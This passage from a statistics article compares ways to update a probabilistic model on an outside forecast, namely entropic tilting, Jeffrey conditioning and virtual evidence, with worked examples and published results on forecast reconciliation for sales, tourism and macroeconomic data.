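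log [f(y) / p(y)] + 1 − τ g(y) − κ = 0

and therefore

f(y) ∝ p(y) exp(τ g(y))

One then adjusts τ until the average of g(y) equals m.

Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, also give a proof without calculus. The logarithm of f(y)/p(y) is τ g(y) plus a constant, so its average is the same under every distribution that matches the forecast. For any such distribution h, it follows that

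D(h ‖ p) = D(h ‖ f) + D(f ‖ p)

The term D(h ‖ f) is positive unless h equals f, so no other matching distribution is as close to the base model.

For a 70% forecast of rain, the tilt multiplies the rain cells by exp(τ) = 3.5 relative to the others, which is Jeffrey's rule again. A stated mean leads to something new. Write N(0, 1) for a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the forecaster states a mean of 1. The tilted density is proportional to

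exp(−y²/2) exp(τy) ∝ exp(−(y − τ)²/2)

This is a normal distribution with mean τ and variance 1, so matching the forecast mean of 1 requires τ = 1, and the result is N(1, 1). The mean moves to the forecast and the variance doesn't change. Virtual evidence with the bell curve N(1, 1) as its likelihood would give N(0.5, 0.5), which moves the mean only half as far and halves the variance.

Like the other two rules, tilting leaves p(x | y) unchanged. In the earlier temperature example, the base model gives 10 ± 4 degrees for the season's average, x, and 10 ± 5 for tomorrow's temperature, y. If the forecast gives a mean of 14 for tomorrow, tilting moves the mean of x to 12.6 and doesn't change either standard deviation.

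For some base models, no weights of the form exp(τy) can match the forecast mean. If extreme values are common enough, as in the Cauchy distribution, exp(τy) grows faster than the density falls, so the total weight is infinite. When simulated draws represent the base model, no weights can produce a mean above the largest draw.

Even when a solution exists, a large shift puts most of the weight on a few draws. The effective sample size, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures this. Tilting 10,000 draws from N(0, 1) to a mean of 1 leaves an effective sample of about 3,700, and tilting them to a mean of 2 leaves about 180. Tallman and West use the effective sample size to gauge how well a forecast fits the base model.

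### A few quantiles

Suppose the forecaster gives quartiles of 12, 14 and 16 degrees for tomorrow's temperature. These divide the scale into four ranges, each with probability 0.25. Tallman and West show that the tilt then has an exact solution, which multiplies the base density in each range by the range's stated probability divided by its base probability.

| Temperature | Base model | Forecast | Multiplier |
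|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12 | 0.655 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 12 to 14 | 0.133 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| 14 to 16 | 0.097 | 0.25 | 2.58 |
| Above 16 | 0.115 | 0.25 | 2.17 |

This is Jeffrey conditioning with the four ranges as the possible values of the forecast variable. Tilting therefore rests on the same assumption, that the listener should adopt the forecast. The base model gave temperatures above 14 degrees a probability of 21%, and the update raises it to 50% regardless of the listener's reasons for the 21%. As the forecaster states more quantiles, the result approaches Jeffrey conditioning on the full distribution.

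Within each range, the base model still determines the shape of the updated distribution. At 12 degrees the multiplier jumps from 0.38 to 1.88, so the updated density is about five times as high just above 12 as just below it, although nothing in the forecast suggests such a step. The tails can also be wrong. The updated distribution gives temperatures below 5 degrees a probability of 6%, but a forecaster with these quartiles may well have had in mind a bell curve of 14 ± 3, which gives those temperatures only 0.1%.

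Fitting a smooth curve to the quantiles avoids the jumps but adds an assumption about the curve's shape. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) fits a skewed, heavy-tailed curve to reference quantiles for economic growth, then replaces the model's own distribution with it while preserving the rank order of the simulated draws. Matano and Irie use the quantiles directly, without completing a distribution. Their cinema expert gave three quartiles and two values described as "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high", which they read as the 1% and 99% quantiles. They entered the five numbers into predictive synthesis as separate point forecasts and let the model supply the uncertainty. This method requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

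### Ranges and bounds

A range such as "12 to 16 degrees" can mean several things. If the forecaster gives it a probability of 80%, tilting multiplies the base model's density by 3.5 inside the range and by 0.26 outside it. The remaining 20% keeps the base model's proportions, with 17% below the range and 3% above it. If the forecaster meant the middle 80%, with 10% on each side, the listener should use the end points as the 10% and 90% quantiles.

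The forecaster may instead give a range for the mean. Tallman and West cover this case with relaxed entropic tilting, which treats the stated values as bounds, not exact targets. Suppose the base model's mean is 10 degrees and the forecaster says the mean will be at least 12. The divergence grows as the mean moves further from 10, so the closest permitted distribution has a mean of exactly 12. If the forecaster says the mean will be between 12 and 16, the result is the same. The relaxed version therefore assumes that the forecaster disagrees with the base model as little as the statement allows.

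With several lower bounds at once, matching every bound exactly isn't always the best solution, although Tallman and West say it is. Suppose tomorrow's temperature and the next day's both have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, with a correlation of 0.8, and the forecaster states means of at least 15 and at least 11. Matching both numbers exactly gives a divergence of 1.0. Raising only tomorrow's mean to 15 also raises the next day's to 14 through the correlation, which satisfies both bounds with a divergence of 0.5. Exact matching is the best solution only if none of the τs is negative. Here the τ for the second day is negative, because matching its bound exactly requires lowering its mean from 14 to 11.

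### Learning or imposing

West (2021), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, justifies tilting without treating the forecast as evidence. His main example is a company that predicts sales of many products and wants to know what a given total would imply for each one. The usual method conditions on the total as if someone had observed it. West objects that the total often comes from another model or a "what-if" question, so it is not a random draw from the company's own model. He treats choosing a new distribution as a decision about how to impose the total while changing the original distribution as little as possible.

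His construction sets the probability that y lies in some range S to 1 − ε. With p(S) as the base model's probability for that range, draws inside it receive a weight of

(1 − ε)(1 − p(S)) / (ε p(S))

relative to draws outside. If S is a narrow band around the required total and ε is close to zero, almost all the weight falls inside the band, and the result is close to ordinary conditioning on it.

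West's argument is more convincing for what-if questions than for forecasts. Someone who asks what would happen if sales reached a certain total isn't claiming that they will. A weather forecaster has learned something, and West's objection doesn't rule out treating the forecaster's report as data.

Taking the unstated part from the base model is also easier to justify for scenarios than for outside forecasts. Adrian and colleagues tilt a central bank's main forecast to match each of its scenarios because economists design the scenarios as departures from that forecast. An outside forecaster may never have seen the listener's base model, so there is less reason to expect the unstated parts of the forecast to agree with it.

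### Outside forecasts in macroeconomic models

Macroeconomists often use a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each of several economic series from the recent past of all of them. To include an outside forecast of one series, such as an interest rate, they traditionally fixed its future path at exact values. In *Density-Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models*, Andersson, Palmqvist and Waggoner (2010) conditioned on a full distribution instead. They found in two applications that ignoring the outside forecast's uncertainty made the distributions of the other series too narrow.

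For normal distributions there are exact formulas. If the outside forecast gives y a mean m and a variance W, then

new mean of x = E(x) + b (m − E(y))

new variance of x = var(x | y) + b² W

where b is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of y. In the temperature example, b is 0.64 and var(x | y) is 5.76. If the forecaster states only "14 degrees", the listener has to choose W.

| Uncertainty assigned to the 14 | Tomorrow's temperature | Season's average |
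|---|---|---|
| None | 14 ± 0 | 12.6 ± 2.4 |
| A standard deviation of 3 | 14 ± 3 | 12.6 ± 3.1 |
| The base model's own, 5 | 14 ± 5 | 12.6 ± 4.0 |

Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez (2018) prove in *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* that these formulas give the same answer as tilting to both m and W. Tilting to the mean alone corresponds to the last row.

The last row is a common choice. *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* (2025) uses it to shift the means while preserving the uncertainty, and *Decision synthesis in monetary policy* (2024) calls it conservative. But it can't be right as a general policy for learning from forecasts. If every forecast had the base model's variance of 25, the identity behind the variance test of Munk and colleagues implies that the forecast means would have zero variance, so the forecaster would always announce a mean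 of 10.

Robertson and colleagues discussed how to choose the variance when they matched a model's mean forecasts of the US federal funds rate to those implied by futures prices. They let the tilt determine it, but noted that one could instead shrink it to almost nothing or set it to the variance of the futures market's past errors. Only the last option uses information about how accurate the outside forecaster is.

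Sometimes the outside source supplies more than a mean. In *Conditional density forecasting*, Montes-Galdón, Paredes and Wolf (2023) fitted a skewed curve to the distribution of future oil prices implied by options, then tilted a model of the euro area to match it. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the tilt moved the median inflation forecast for the first two periods almost to the model's previous 84% quantile.

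Even a full distribution doesn't give the reason for the forecast. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues consider a federal funds rate of 1% for two years. Ordinary conditioning lowers the forecasts of inflation and output, because the central bank usually cuts rates when the economy is weak. If the bank instead cuts rates for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, both forecasts rise. Conditioning on the interest rate alone assumes that the rate is low for the usual reasons, which is another form of the rigidity condition.

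### Expert opinion as a loss function

Cooney and White (2023), in *Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models*, start from the fact that experts can judge things like survival times more easily than a model's parameters. Their method gives each parameter value θ a loss, which is larger when θ implies a survival time further from the expert's opinion:

new p(θ) ∝ p(θ) exp(−loss(θ))

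They set the loss to minus the logarithm of the expert's density, so exp(−loss) is that density. The formula therefore multiplies by the expert's density, as virtual evidence does, although Cooney and White want the result to match the expert.

Multiplying the model's prior by the expert's distribution reproduces the expert's distribution only if the prior is flat on the quantity that the expert judged. In Cooney and White's example, the expert's distribution for the median survival time is centred on 0.73 units of time. A flat prior on the death rate favours short survival times, so the multiplication moves the centre to 0.58. To prevent this, they divide by the prior that the model implies for the median survival time, or give the median itself a flat prior. The division is the same q/p conversion that turns virtual evidence into Jeffrey conditioning.

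The analyst also has to choose a full curve for the expert's opinion. Cooney and White allow any shape, including a heavy-tailed curve or a histogram, so whatever the expert didn't state comes from the analyst or from further questions to the expert, not from the base model. They then multiply in the likelihood of any data, which is correct only if the expert hasn't already used the same data.

### Multiplying in a completed distribution

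The most serious mistake is to complete a forecast by tilting and then use the result as a virtual likelihood. Suppose the forecaster gives only a mean of 10 degrees, which is also the base model's mean. Tilting changes nothing, so the completed forecast is the base model's distribution, 10 ± 5. Multiplying that into the base model reduces the standard deviation of tomorrow's temperature from 5 to 3.5 and that of the season's average from 4 to 3.3. The forecaster gave no information about the spread, so the added confidence comes from counting the base model twice.

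Completing the forecast without using the base model can cause a different error. If the listener completes the quartiles of 12, 14 and 16 as 14 ± 3 and multiplies this into a base model of 10 ± 5, the result is 12.9 ± 2.6, and the probability of more than 14 degrees falls from the forecast's 50% to 34%. This is correct if the forecaster started from a flat prior. If the forecaster also started from 10 ± 5, dividing that prior out of the forecast leaves evidence equivalent to a reading of 16.3 ± 3.8. Multiplying this into the base model gives 14 ± 3.

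With only a mean, the listener can't carry out this division even if they know the forecaster's prior. If that prior is 10 ± 5, a reading of 16.3 ± 3.8 and a reading of 18 ± 5 both lead to a mean of 14. The forecast's standard deviation would distinguish these two pieces of evidence, but the forecaster didn't report it.

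## How well has conditioning on forecasts worked in practice?

The clearest evidence comes from forecast reconciliation, which adjusts separate forecasts of parts and totals so that they add up. Suppose a shop uses one model to forecast a product's sales in each half of next year and another to forecast the whole year. If the first model predicts 2 sales and then 4, and the second predicts 9, the forecasts contradict each other. Once the actual sales are known, researchers can check which way of reconciling the forecasts worked best.

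The simplest solution is to add up the forecasts of the parts and ignore the forecast of the total, but this wastes information, because totals are smoother than their parts and often show seasonal patterns more clearly. Reconciliation uses the forecasts of both the parts and the total. Here, the parts are x, the total is the forecast variable y, and the forecasts of the parts supply the base model.

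### Multiplying in the forecast of a total

Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu (2022), in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series*, apply virtual evidence to counts such as monthly sales. They multiply the forecasts of the parts together, assuming that the parts are independent. This gives a joint distribution of the parts, which determines the distribution of their total. They then multiply the joint distribution by the separate forecast of the total, used as a virtual likelihood, and rescale. If there are several totals, such as quarters and years, they repeat this step for each one.

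In their smallest example, each half-year's count is 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally probable. A separate forecast gives the year's total a 0.5 probability of being 0, 0.2 of being 1 and 0.3 of being 2. The last column shows Jeffrey conditioning for comparison.

| First half, second half | Base model | Forecast of the total | Virtual evidence | Jeffrey conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
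| 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.3 |

For virtual evidence, multiplying the second and third columns gives 0.125, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.075. Dividing these products by their sum, 0.3, gives the fourth column. The two rules differ most for a total of 1. The yearly forecast gives this total a probability of 0.2, but the base model gives it 0.5 because two combinations produce it. Virtual evidence combines these probabilities into 0.333, whereas Jeffrey conditioning keeps the 0.2 and splits it equally between the two combinations.

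Virtual evidence would be correct if the yearly model had started with equal probabilities for all three totals and then learned from separate data. But the yearly model learns from past yearly totals, which are sums of the same counts that the half-year model learns from. A perfect half-year model would make the yearly forecast redundant. Reconciliation can still help because real models make partly different errors.

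The shop's forecasts of 2, 4 and 9 come from a second example, in which each forecast is a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts whose variance equals its mean. The half-year forecasts imply a mean total of 6. After multiplying in the yearly forecast of 9, Corani and colleagues report a mean total of 7.2, estimated by simulation (the exact mean is 7.1). The means of the halves rise from 2 and 4 to 2.4 and 4.8. The halves also become negatively correlated, since more sales in one half leave fewer for the other.

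The two forecasts of the total had variances of 6 and 9, but the variance of the total falls to 3.6 because virtual evidence treats them as separate pieces of information. Jeffrey conditioning would give the total a mean of 9 and a variance of 9, and the halves would have means of 3 and 6.

When counts are low, virtual evidence can change a forecast even if both models give the same one. Suppose two half-year forecasts imply a Poisson total with a mean of 0.5, and the yearly forecast is the same. Jeffrey conditioning would leave the forecast unchanged. Virtual evidence multiplies the two distributions, and because both make zero the most probable total, the mean falls to 0.22. If both models were fitted to the same record of slow sales, lowering the mean counts that record twice.

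### Car parts, syphilis cases and hospital patients

Corani and colleagues tested the method on 219 series of monthly car-part sales, 53 of syphilis cases in the United States and 135 of hospital patient counts, all with values below 30. For each series, they forecast the 12 individual months of a year and 16 totals over periods of two, three, four, six and twelve months within it.

Their main baseline was Gaussian reconciliation, which replaces every forecast with a bell curve. The table shows skill scores against this baseline. A skill score is the difference between the two methods' errors divided by the average of those errors, so a score of 0.27 means an error about 24% smaller than the baseline's. Intermittent series have many periods in which nothing happens.

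| | Intermittent series | Energy score | Absolute error | 90% intervals | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts | 94% | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Syphilis | 47% | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Hospital | 0% | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The energy score normally measures the quality of the joint distribution over all levels. But Corani and colleagues set its exponent to 2, which makes it depend only on the squared error of the mean forecast. The last two columns are therefore better evidence that the method also got the spread right.

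Gaussian reconciliation also multiplies in the forecasts of the totals, so the table compares two versions of virtual evidence. Skewed count distributions scored better on rare events than Gaussian ones, which often produced intervals that included negative sales. On the hospital series, where Gaussian distributions fit well, the two versions performed almost identically. Cutting off the negative values made the Gaussian version worse, with energy skills of −0.19 on car parts and −0.21 on syphilis.

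The method's energy skills against the unreconciled forecasts were 0.34, 0.28 and 0.03, so using both kinds of forecast helped. Corani and colleagues did not test Jeffrey conditioning, but Jeffrey conditioning on the annual forecast leaves that forecast unchanged, so its score on the annual totals would equal the unreconciled forecast's. On car parts, virtual evidence beat the unreconciled annual forecasts by 0.80 on absolute error and 1.22 on 90% intervals, so adopting those forecasts would have been a mistake. The car-part series lasted about four years on average, including the test year, so the annual model was fitted to only about three values. We can't make the same comparison for single months, because Jeffrey conditioning would have changed those forecasts too.

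Corani and colleagues also found that the intervals were sometimes too short, and suggested modelling the correlations between the forecasts. The method treats the 16 forecasts of totals as independent evidence, but they all come from one monthly record, and ignoring this dependence would make the intervals too short. In the worst case, the forecasts at all six levels are equally precise about the year's total and share exactly the same error. Multiplying them together would then cut the variance of the total to a sixth, and a 90% interval would contain the true total only about half the time.

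### Minimum-trace reconciliation

For bell curves, virtual evidence gives the same answer as a standard method that statisticians derived without Bayes' rule. Suppose a country has two regions, each with its own model, and each model forecasts 10 ± 3 visitors (in thousands). If the regions are independent, the forecasts imply a national total of 20 with a variance of 9 + 9 = 18. A third model forecasts the total as 26 ± 3, with a variance of 9.

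Corani, Azzimonti and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Hierarchical Forecast via Bayes' Rule*, treat the 26 as a noisy reading of the sum of the regions. The gap between the forecasts is 6, and each region moves by the fraction

variance of the region / (variance of the sum + variance of the total's forecast) = 9 / (18 + 9) = 1/3

of the gap. The forecast for each region becomes 12 and the total becomes 24 ± 2.4. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, uses the same calculation to update a predicted position with a new reading.

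Minimum-trace reconciliation instead starts from each model's past errors. It assumes the forecasts are right on average and finds the weighted combination with the smallest sum of error variances (the "trace"). Here it gives the total's forecast a weight of 2/3 and the sum of the regions a weight of 1/3, which again gives 24. Corani and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same means whenever they use the same variances and covariances.

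Minimum-trace reconciliation is also much easier to find in software. *Forecast Reconciliation in R* (Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 packages or package families for R and Python. Eight offer minimum-trace or similar regression methods, and only two offer explicitly Bayesian ones. Many forecasters who have never heard of virtual evidence may therefore be using an equivalent method.

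The equivalence also shows how errors that tend to occur together affect the answer. Corani and colleagues give the example of a special event that raises most series at once, so that the forecasts of the parts and the total are all too low. Let c be the covariance between the error of the summed regional forecasts and the error of the total's forecast. The best weight on the total's forecast is

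(18 − c) / (27 − 2c)

If c is 0, the weight is 2/3, as before. If c is 9, the weight is 1 and the result is 26 ± 3, the same as Jeffrey conditioning. We would see a covariance of 9 if the total's forecaster had all the information behind the regional forecasts and used it well. So for bell curves, virtual evidence and Jeffrey conditioning correspond to two values of c, and a forecaster can estimate c from past errors. In the 2019 experiments, estimating the covariance produced more accurate distributions than assuming it was zero.

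### Reading the total's forecast as a posterior

In a master's thesis supervised by David Tolpin and Eyal Shimony, Elgavish assumes that the models for the parts and the total are all based on the same history. The total's forecast is then a posterior, so Elgavish uses Jeffrey's rule, which divides out what the base model already implies about the total. For bell curves, this means subtracting precisions. In the two-region example, the total has a precision of 1/9 in the forecast and 1/18 in the base model, so the forecast adds 1/18. Each region becomes 13 ± 2.6, compared with 12 ± 2.4 under virtual evidence.

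Elgavish's method can also make forecasts less certain. If the forecast of the total were 26 ± 6, its precision would be 1/36, and subtracting 1/18 would leave −1/36, a negative precision that no separate piece of evidence can have. The update would widen each region's forecast from ±3 to ±3.7, whereas virtual evidence would narrow it to ±2.7. Widening makes sense if the regional forecasts were overconfident or if their errors are positively correlated. A model fitted to the total can pick up such correlations from the total's past variation, while a base model that treats the regions as independent leaves them out.

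Elgavish compared this method with the 2019 method of Corani and colleagues, in the version that assumes independent errors. The real data were monthly numbers of tourists in seven Australian states, split 50 different ways into five years of training and two years of testing. The score is the average negative log probability density at the true values, so lower is better. The unreconciled forecasts scored 60.56, virtual evidence 61.19 and Elgavish's method 59.35. The 1.84 difference between the two methods means that Elgavish's gave the true values about 1.3 times as much density per state.

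Virtual evidence did slightly worse here than no reconciliation at all. Elgavish's explanation is that the state forecasts had accurate means but too little spread, and virtual evidence reduced the spread further. In simulations with four noisy sine waves, Elgavish's method scored best at six of the seven noise levels. The exception was zero noise, where the original forecasts were already accurate and more confidence improved the score. When Elgavish shifted the forecasts of the parts at random, the method scored best at all seven levels.

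These results favour Jeffrey's rule when the forecasts of the parts are overconfident, but the evidence is limited. The standard errors on the tourism data were about 0.4, and the 50 test periods overlapped, so the true uncertainty is larger. Elgavish also didn't test the version of the 2019 method that estimates the covariance between errors, which might have reduced the difference.

### Conditioning on the sum

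A later paper, *Efficient probabilistic reconciliation of forecasts for real-valued and count time series* (Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani, 2022), instead describes the update as conditioning on the parts adding up to the total. One can picture this as drawing values for the parts and the total from their separate forecasts and keeping only the draws that add up. In the half-year example, 30% of draws would add up, and 41.7% of those would have a count of zero in both halves, which matches the result from virtual evidence.

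The two descriptions agree whenever the forecasts of the parts and the total are independent. If the forecasts are dependent, the forecaster can include the dependence in the joint distribution before conditioning. *Discrete forecast reconciliation* (2023) describes the result as a rescaled "slice" through the original distribution. It proposes an alternative that learns from past forecasts how to move probability to combinations that add up from those that don't.

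The hardest test, which involved thousands of products, comes from *Probabilistic reconciliation of mixed-type hierarchical time series* (Zambon, Azzimonti and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes two methods for cases where some forecasts are count distributions and others are continuous. Mixed conditioning multiplies in the forecasts of the totals, as virtual evidence does. Top-down conditioning, according to the software documentation, *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation of mixed hierarchies*, first reconciles the totals with one another and then updates the parts to match. The second step resembles Jeffrey conditioning because the totals keep the distribution they had after the first step.

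*Reconciliation of M5 hierarchy with mixed-type forecasts* (Azzimonti, Zambon and colleagues, 2024) compares the methods on one day's sales at a single store, with 3,049 items and 11 totals. The table shows the average skill relative to the unreconciled forecasts, on the same scale as before.

| | Mixed conditioning | Top-down conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Totals, absolute error | −0.13 | 0.00 |
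| Totals, 90% intervals | −0.73 | 0.02 |
| Totals, whole distribution | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| Items, absolute error | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Items, 90% intervals | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Items, whole distribution | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Mixed conditioning made the forecasts of the totals much worse, while top-down conditioning left them about as good as before. Azzimonti and colleagues attribute the worse forecasts to the assumption that the items are independent and to small biases in the item forecasts, which add up to a large bias in the total.

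Even a weak correlation matters with so many items. If each item's sales have a variance of 1 and the items are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 55. A correlation of just 0.01 between every pair raises that to 310, so a base model that assumes independence is far too confident about the total. If the store's own forecast of its total has a standard deviation of 310, virtual evidence gives that forecast a weight of only 3%. A bias of 0.1 units per item would also shift the total by 305 units, and the store's forecast would barely correct the error.

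This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two rules on real data, and the method closer to Jeffrey's rule did better. But it covers only one store on one day, and the forecasts of the totals there were much better than the sums of the item forecasts. The result was the reverse for car parts, where the annual forecasts were poor and virtual evidence improved on them.

### Uncertainty about the errors themselves

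Estimating the covariances between errors avoids assuming independence, but the estimates can be poor. A set of 27 series has 378 variances and covariances, and a forecaster may have only a few years of monthly data to estimate them from. Minimum-trace reconciliation treats the estimates as exact. It also narrows the intervals by the same amount however much the forecasts disagree. In the example of the two regions, the total would have a standard deviation of 2.4 whether its separate forecast was 26 or 60.

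In *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025), Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues put a prior on the covariances, update it with past errors, and then condition on the sum as before. The result is a t-distribution, which has an exact formula and looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. Its spread grows with the gap between the forecast of the total and the sum of the parts, because an unexpectedly large gap suggests that the forecasts were less accurate than the estimates implied.

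Conditioning on forecasts has been tested on overnight stays in the 26 Swiss cantons and on two Australian tourism datasets. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time.

| | Minimum trace | With uncertain covariances |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss, monthly | 83% | 88% |
| Australian, monthly, 55 months of training | 88% | 91% |
| Australian, monthly, 110 months of training | 91% | 93% |
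| Australian, quarterly, 25 quarters of training | 86% | 91% |
| Australian, quarterly, 40 quarters of training | 87% | 92% |

The new intervals were better in every case but still too narrow. The mean forecasts were about as accurate as before, so the gain came almost entirely from the spread. Carrara and colleagues also tried a version that used the same prior but kept only the most probable set of covariances. On the Swiss data, it gave the worst distributions of the four versions they compared, which suggests that the improvement came from allowing for uncertainty in the covariances and not from the prior alone.

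### Rates and ratios

Some forecasts must satisfy a constraint other than a sum. For example, an immigration rate is the number of immigrants divided by the population, so separate forecasts of all three can contradict each other. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (Biswas, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) extends conditioning to such cases, using a bell curve to approximate the result because exact answers aren't available. The paper compares this method with projection, which moves each simulated set of values to the nearest set that satisfies the constraint.

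The table shows an error score for the whole distribution, relative to the unreconciled forecasts, so values below 1 are improvements.

| | Conditioning | Best projection |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration rates in Swiss cantons | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Citizenship rates in Swiss cantons | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| States' shares of Australian tourism | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Conditioning had the best score each time, but the differences were small. It was significantly different from every other method only on the immigration data. On the tourism data, it was not significantly different from the unreconciled forecasts. Conditioning was much faster, taking about 0.06 seconds on the immigration data compared with 5 seconds for projection. In simulations, the gains shrank as the number of series in the constraint grew.

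Biswas and colleagues assume that the forecast of a rate is independent of the forecasts of the counts used to calculate it, and they acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. Past rates are calculated from past counts, so a model of the rate uses the same data as the models of the counts.

Ratios also introduce an ambiguity that sums don't have. Conditioning on "the rate equals immigrants divided by population" gives a slightly different distribution from conditioning on "immigrants equal the rate times the population", although the two statements are equivalent. Under Biswas and colleagues' definition, switching from the first statement to the second divides the probability density at each point by the population. This makes almost no difference if the population forecast is accurate to within 1%, but it could matter for a small and uncertain population.
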